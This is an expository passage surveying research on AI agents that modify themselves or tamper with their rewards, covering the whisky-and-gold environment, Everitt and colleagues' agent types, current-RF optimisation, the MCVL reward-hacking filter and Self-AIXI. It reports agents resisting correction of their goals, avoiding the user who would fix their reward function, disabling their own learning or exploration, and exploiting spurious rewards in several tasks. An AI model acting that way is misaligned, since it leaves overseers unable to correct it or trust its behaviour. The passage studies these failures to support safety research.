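What the model learns depends on whether the record shows the action the agent chose or the one it actually took. Suppose the drunken agent tries to go right and a random move takes it up. If the record has "up", the model learns that moving up works as usual, and it gets no evidence that the agent will have trouble going right later. If the record has "right", the model learns that going right often fails after drinking. The whisky's effect is then part of the environment, like a slippery floor, and Q-learning could learn to avoid it.

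Leike and colleagues encountered this issue in another of their environments, where an off-switch sometimes overrides the agent's action. Rainbow behaved as the theory predicted only after they trained it on the executed action instead of the one it had proposed. MuZero also trains on executed actions. If a self-modification made it pick worse actions, its model could still predict the result of each action correctly while its search continued to simulate good ones. If the change damaged its motors instead, the executed commands would stop working, and the model could learn that.

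#### What the test can't settle

Both versions of Rainbow drank many times during training, so neither result shows whether an agent would notice a change to itself before making it. Drinking also lowers the agent's own reward, so Leike and colleagues class the problem as one of robustness and point out that any agent gains by overcoming such problems. Not drinking serves both the designers' goal and the agent's reward, which isn't true of avoiding reward tampering.

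*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the environment with an agent that receives a written description of the grid. The description calls the whisky an "item" worth 5 and doesn't mention random actions or self-modification. This wording matters for any agent that may have learned from text what whisky does to people. It also means the agent has to discover the effect through experience, so the experiment again tests whether the agent learns after the change has happened. A test of foresight would have to keep the agent from drinking the whisky during training, as in the shop experiment with the scoreboard, while letting it encounter other things that alter its behaviour.

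### What the theory assumes the agent knows

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011) analysed whether a rational agent would choose to modify itself if its actions could replace its program. Everitt and colleagues (2016) built on that work and compared three kinds of agent. Each has a utility function, an internal rule that scores what happens. Reinforcement learning is the special case where the score is the latest reward.

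Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug. By sending a certain command, the agent can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Suppose the agent earns an average of 0.6 per step by playing well, and would earn 0.1 per step if it stopped trying to play well. With γ = 0.9, continuing to play well has a value of 6.

| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects later actions to come from | Value of sending the command |
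|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its later utility functions | Its present or its later policy | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its later policy | 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent sends the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it doesn't account for its play getting worse, and it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses. Everitt and colleagues (2016) prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to will also act optimally by its original utility function in every situation it actually reaches.

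This strengthens a result in Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). Hibbard's agent modifies itself only for a strict gain in value, and he proves that it therefore will not change its utility function or discount factor. Everitt and colleagues drop that requirement. They note that Hibbard's result shows only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, which is also true of ignorant agents.

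MuZero comes closest to the ignorant agent. Everitt and colleagues expect ignorance to be typical of agents whose designers assumed that actions can't affect the agent itself. MuZero's search makes that assumption whenever it imagines a change to itself and then uses its present networks to choose the actions that follow. So MuZero would install the harmful update to get the reward of 8, not in order to change itself.

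The proofs provide little evidence about whether an agent would *discover* such an option, because in all three cases the agent already knows which modification each action makes. Everitt and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption next, replacing it with a general ability to learn about the consequences of self-modification. A year later, Leike and colleagues similarly observed that Orseau and Ring's work and its successors had shown that an agent can avoid harming itself when the effects of a change are predictable. Researchers had mostly not studied agents that change themselves through actions whose effects they don't know at first.

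The realistic agent also has drawbacks. If its utility function is wrong, it will resist correction. An agent that is supposed to learn its goals gradually may prefer to stop learning, and one that is supposed to explore may turn off its exploration, because exploring usually lowers reward in the short run. These are self-modifications too, and a realistic agent would seek them if its model could predict them. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent hacking the program that reports its wins, since that changes the reward it receives but not its utility function.

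### Planning with today's reward function

Everitt and colleagues (2021) apply the same idea to reward functions. They call the design current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for "reward function", and trace it to Schmidhuber's Gödel machines. Let S be a state and Θ the setting of the reward function. An ordinary agent planning at time k adds up R(S_t; Θ_t), the reward each future state will earn under the setting in force at time t. A current-RF agent adds up R(S_t; Θ_k), using the setting at time k throughout, so changing the setting no longer makes a given future look better.

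But the agent's later self will act on the later setting, and a planner can deal with this in two ways. It can take the change into account, like the realistic agent, or it can plan as if it will keep pursuing today's objective. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, where the initial setting wrongly rewards rocks and a visit to the user corrects it, the two agents behave very differently:

| Agent | What it does in the grid |
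|---|---|
| Ordinary | Changes the setting so that both rocks and diamonds count, then gathers both |
| Current-RF, plans for its objective changing | Avoids the user and the parameter tiles, and gathers rocks |
| Current-RF, ignores that its objective may change | Neither avoids the user nor changes the tiles itself, and ends up gathering diamonds |

Only the last agent does what the designers want, and it does so because it doesn't foresee its own change. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some versions of Sarsa may naturally plan for a changing objective and that Q-learning may naturally ignore it. If so, the same failure to foresee changes to itself that led Rainbow to drink the whisky would also have left it open to correction. Whether designers should want an agent to foresee such changes therefore depends on who is likely to make them. An agent that foresees them can better protect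 a good reward function from accidents, but it also has a reason to stop its designers from fixing a bad one.

Everitt and colleagues give the conditions under which the agent has no other motive. The reward function must not affect the world directly. If others can inspect it, for example, the agent might rewrite it to persuade them that it will cooperate. Rewards must also depend only on the state, not on the later setting of the reward function. For the agent that plans ahead, the setting must also carry no information about what will happen in the world. Otherwise, the agent might change it just to learn from the user's reaction.

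A value-equivalent model fits this design badly. The agent has to apply its present reward function to imagined states, so those states must contain whatever the function takes as input, such as the number of diamonds in the goal area. MuZero's hidden states needn't contain that information. MuZero instead has a network that predicts observed reward, and if the agent ever experiences a changed setting, training will fit that network to the new rewards as well. To keep its present reward function, the agent would have to control what it learns from.

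### A learner that forecasts its own updates

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built an agent that does this. Their method, MCVL, adds a filter to an ordinary off-policy learner. Whenever the agent has a new experience, the filter checks whether learning from it would make the agent behave worse by its present standards.

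The agent keeps a reward model, trained to predict observed rewards, and a Q-function. When a reward differs from the prediction by more than a threshold, MCVL makes two copies of the agent's networks. It trains one copy on the stored experience alone and the other on the same experience plus the new step, for the same number of updates. It then runs both resulting policies from the same starting states and scores them with

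predicted reward at each of n steps, discounted, + γⁿ · Q at the end,

using the reward model and Q-function as they were before the forecast. If the copy that learned from the new step scores at least as well, the agent stores the step and may learn from it. Otherwise, MCVL discards the step and resets the environment.

In the Box Moving task, the agent should push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a spurious reward of 5. The first time the agent steps on that cell, the reward doesn't match the reward model's prediction. The copy trained on this step learns to keep returning to the cell, which pushes the box down. The old reward model was never trained on the bonus and registers only that the box is moving the wrong way, so this copy gets the lower score and the step is never added to the agent's memory.

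#### Seven tasks

The researchers tested MCVL on four grids and three simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine:

| Task | How the agent can gain reward without doing it |
|---|---|
| Box Moving | Pressing a cell that pays 5 |
| Absent Supervisor | Taking a forbidden shortcut that costs nothing when no supervisor is present |
| Tomato Watering | Stepping into a bucket that makes every tomato look watered |
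| Rocks and Diamonds | Flipping a switch that makes each rock pay 10 instead of −1 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | Holding the arm's tip in a small region for 15 steps, which pays 50 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | Running with hard impacts that upset a motion sensor |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | Running fast with its front end so low that a speed sensor fails |

Over ten runs per task, the ordinary learners hacked their rewards, while MCVL ended up about as good at the intended task as an "oracle", the same learner trained on the true reward. In three of the grids, MCVL reached that level faster than the oracle. On the robots, it did much better than a policy that stopped learning after the initial training, so the filter wasn't just preventing all change.

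The length of the forecast was crucial. In Box Moving, Opryshko and colleagues also tried comparing the agent before and after a single update. This didn't reliably prevent hacking, because one update barely changes behaviour, and by the time behaviour does change, the Q-function and reward model already rate the hack highly. The agent has to forecast much further ahead, before its Q-function and reward model have changed. That means 500 updates in Box Moving and 5,000 or more in the other grids. In Absent Supervisor, each of the two copies trains for 5,000 updates, so one check takes as many updates as the agent's whole run in the full environment. On the robots, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as without the filter.

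Part of MCVL's success may not come from its forecasts. The researchers also tried freezing the reward model after the initial training and training the agent on that model's predictions without a filter. This matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly in Absent Supervisor, where the agent exploited errors in the frozen reward model. It also failed in Tomato Watering, but there MCVL had a model of the grid that the bucket couldn't distort, so the comparison isn't fair. The clearest evidence for forecasting therefore comes from Absent Supervisor alone.

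#### Hack-free data

MCVL needs initial experience without hacking. For the grids, the researchers first trained the agent in versions where it could not hack. For the robots, random movements were enough because they almost never trigger the bonuses. In Box Moving, MCVL did no better than the ordinary learner when it had no initial training. Some runs avoided hacking after 100 steps of initial training. All of them did after 300 steps, when most had not yet learned the best policy.

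If the reward model already values a hack, the filter will let it through, as in the researchers' example of a boat-racing game where an agent circles to collect boosts instead of finishing the course. They also prove that if each score is within ε of the policy's true return, MCVL rejects any step that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. With the discount of 0.95 and the 30-step scoring runs used in most of the grids, a reward model that is off by up to 0.1 can by itself let through a loss of about 3, when the highest possible return is 20. The researchers expect the real errors to be smaller because both copies face the same scoring mistakes, which partly cancel.

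Distribution shift also made MCVL detect hacking less consistently when the researchers raised the number of supervisors shown on the screen from one to ten and changed nothing else.

#### How much the agent foresees

Unlike MuZero, MCVL can predict its own θ′, but it does so by running its training algorithm on a copy, not by using anything its reward model or Q-function has learned. It also makes this prediction only after the agent has had the suspicious experience, so it can refuse to repeat a hack without having noticed it in advance. In most experiments, the scoring runs used the environment's real dynamics. A learned model worked as well in Box Moving, but that model predicted the next observation, not just rewards.

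None of the seven tasks contains anything like the whisky. One could extend the method by applying a proposed change to a copy of the agent and running the copy. A copy with an exploration rate of 0.9 would move mostly at random and score badly before the real agent had drunk anything. But someone would have to tell the agent what whisky does to the copy, or the agent would have to learn this from similar cases.

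### Agents that predict their own actions

Another approach is to have the agent learn to predict its own behaviour. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines such an agent, Self-AIXI, by altering AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and plans exhaustively. AIXI is impossible to compute, but theorists use it as a standard of perfect decision-making. Self-AIXI gives weights to possible environments and to policies it might be following, and it updates the policy weights by watching its own actions. It chooses the action with the highest predicted return, assuming that it then behaves *as it predicts it will*.

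Because these values are on-policy, in whisky and gold they would include the effects of acting randomly after drinking. After a few drinks, Self-AIXI would give more weight to policies that act randomly when drunk, and the whisky would lose its appeal. Such policies would have some weight even before the first drink, and similar experiences could raise it. This is an inference from the definition, since Catt and colleagues don't discuss self-modification.

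Self-AIXI has been compared with MuZero, which trains its policy prior to predict the outcome of its own search and so, in a way, predicts its own improvements. The comparison fails for self-modifications that interfere after the search, because MuZero's policy learns from what the search recommended, whereas Self-AIXI learns from the actions actually taken. If whisky made MuZero replace its chosen moves with random ones, its prior would still predict the moves the search recommended.

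Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI if a certain condition holds, and they conjectured that it would hold except in some exotic cases. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) disprove the conjecture in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They construct a computable environment in which agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, including Self-AIXI, never reach the best response to their own beliefs, so an agent that predicts itself can still settle permanently on a poor policy.

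Meulemans and colleagues also object that Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Their own agents form beliefs about whole "universes", which are hypotheses about the environment and the agent together, including how the agent learns. These hypotheses are the closest match in the literature to the pair (w, θ). They let an agent use evidence about itself to learn about the world, and vice versa. If the shop robot notices that it has started dropping things, it can conclude that the memory stick held a bad update, and if it reads on the stick that the update is faulty, it can predict that it will drop things.

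Their purpose is to explain how similar agents can cooperate. They don't analyse self-modification, and their design has a gap when applied to it. When the fully optimal version of the agent plans, it takes its predictions about the world from the universe model but replaces its predictions about itself with the policy it is trying to optimise. It would therefore assume that it can still choose well after drinking, much as Q-learning does, unless its model treated the drunken stumbling as something the world does to its actions. Versions that plan a few steps and then rely on their self-prediction would include the stumbling, but the counterexample applies to those versions.
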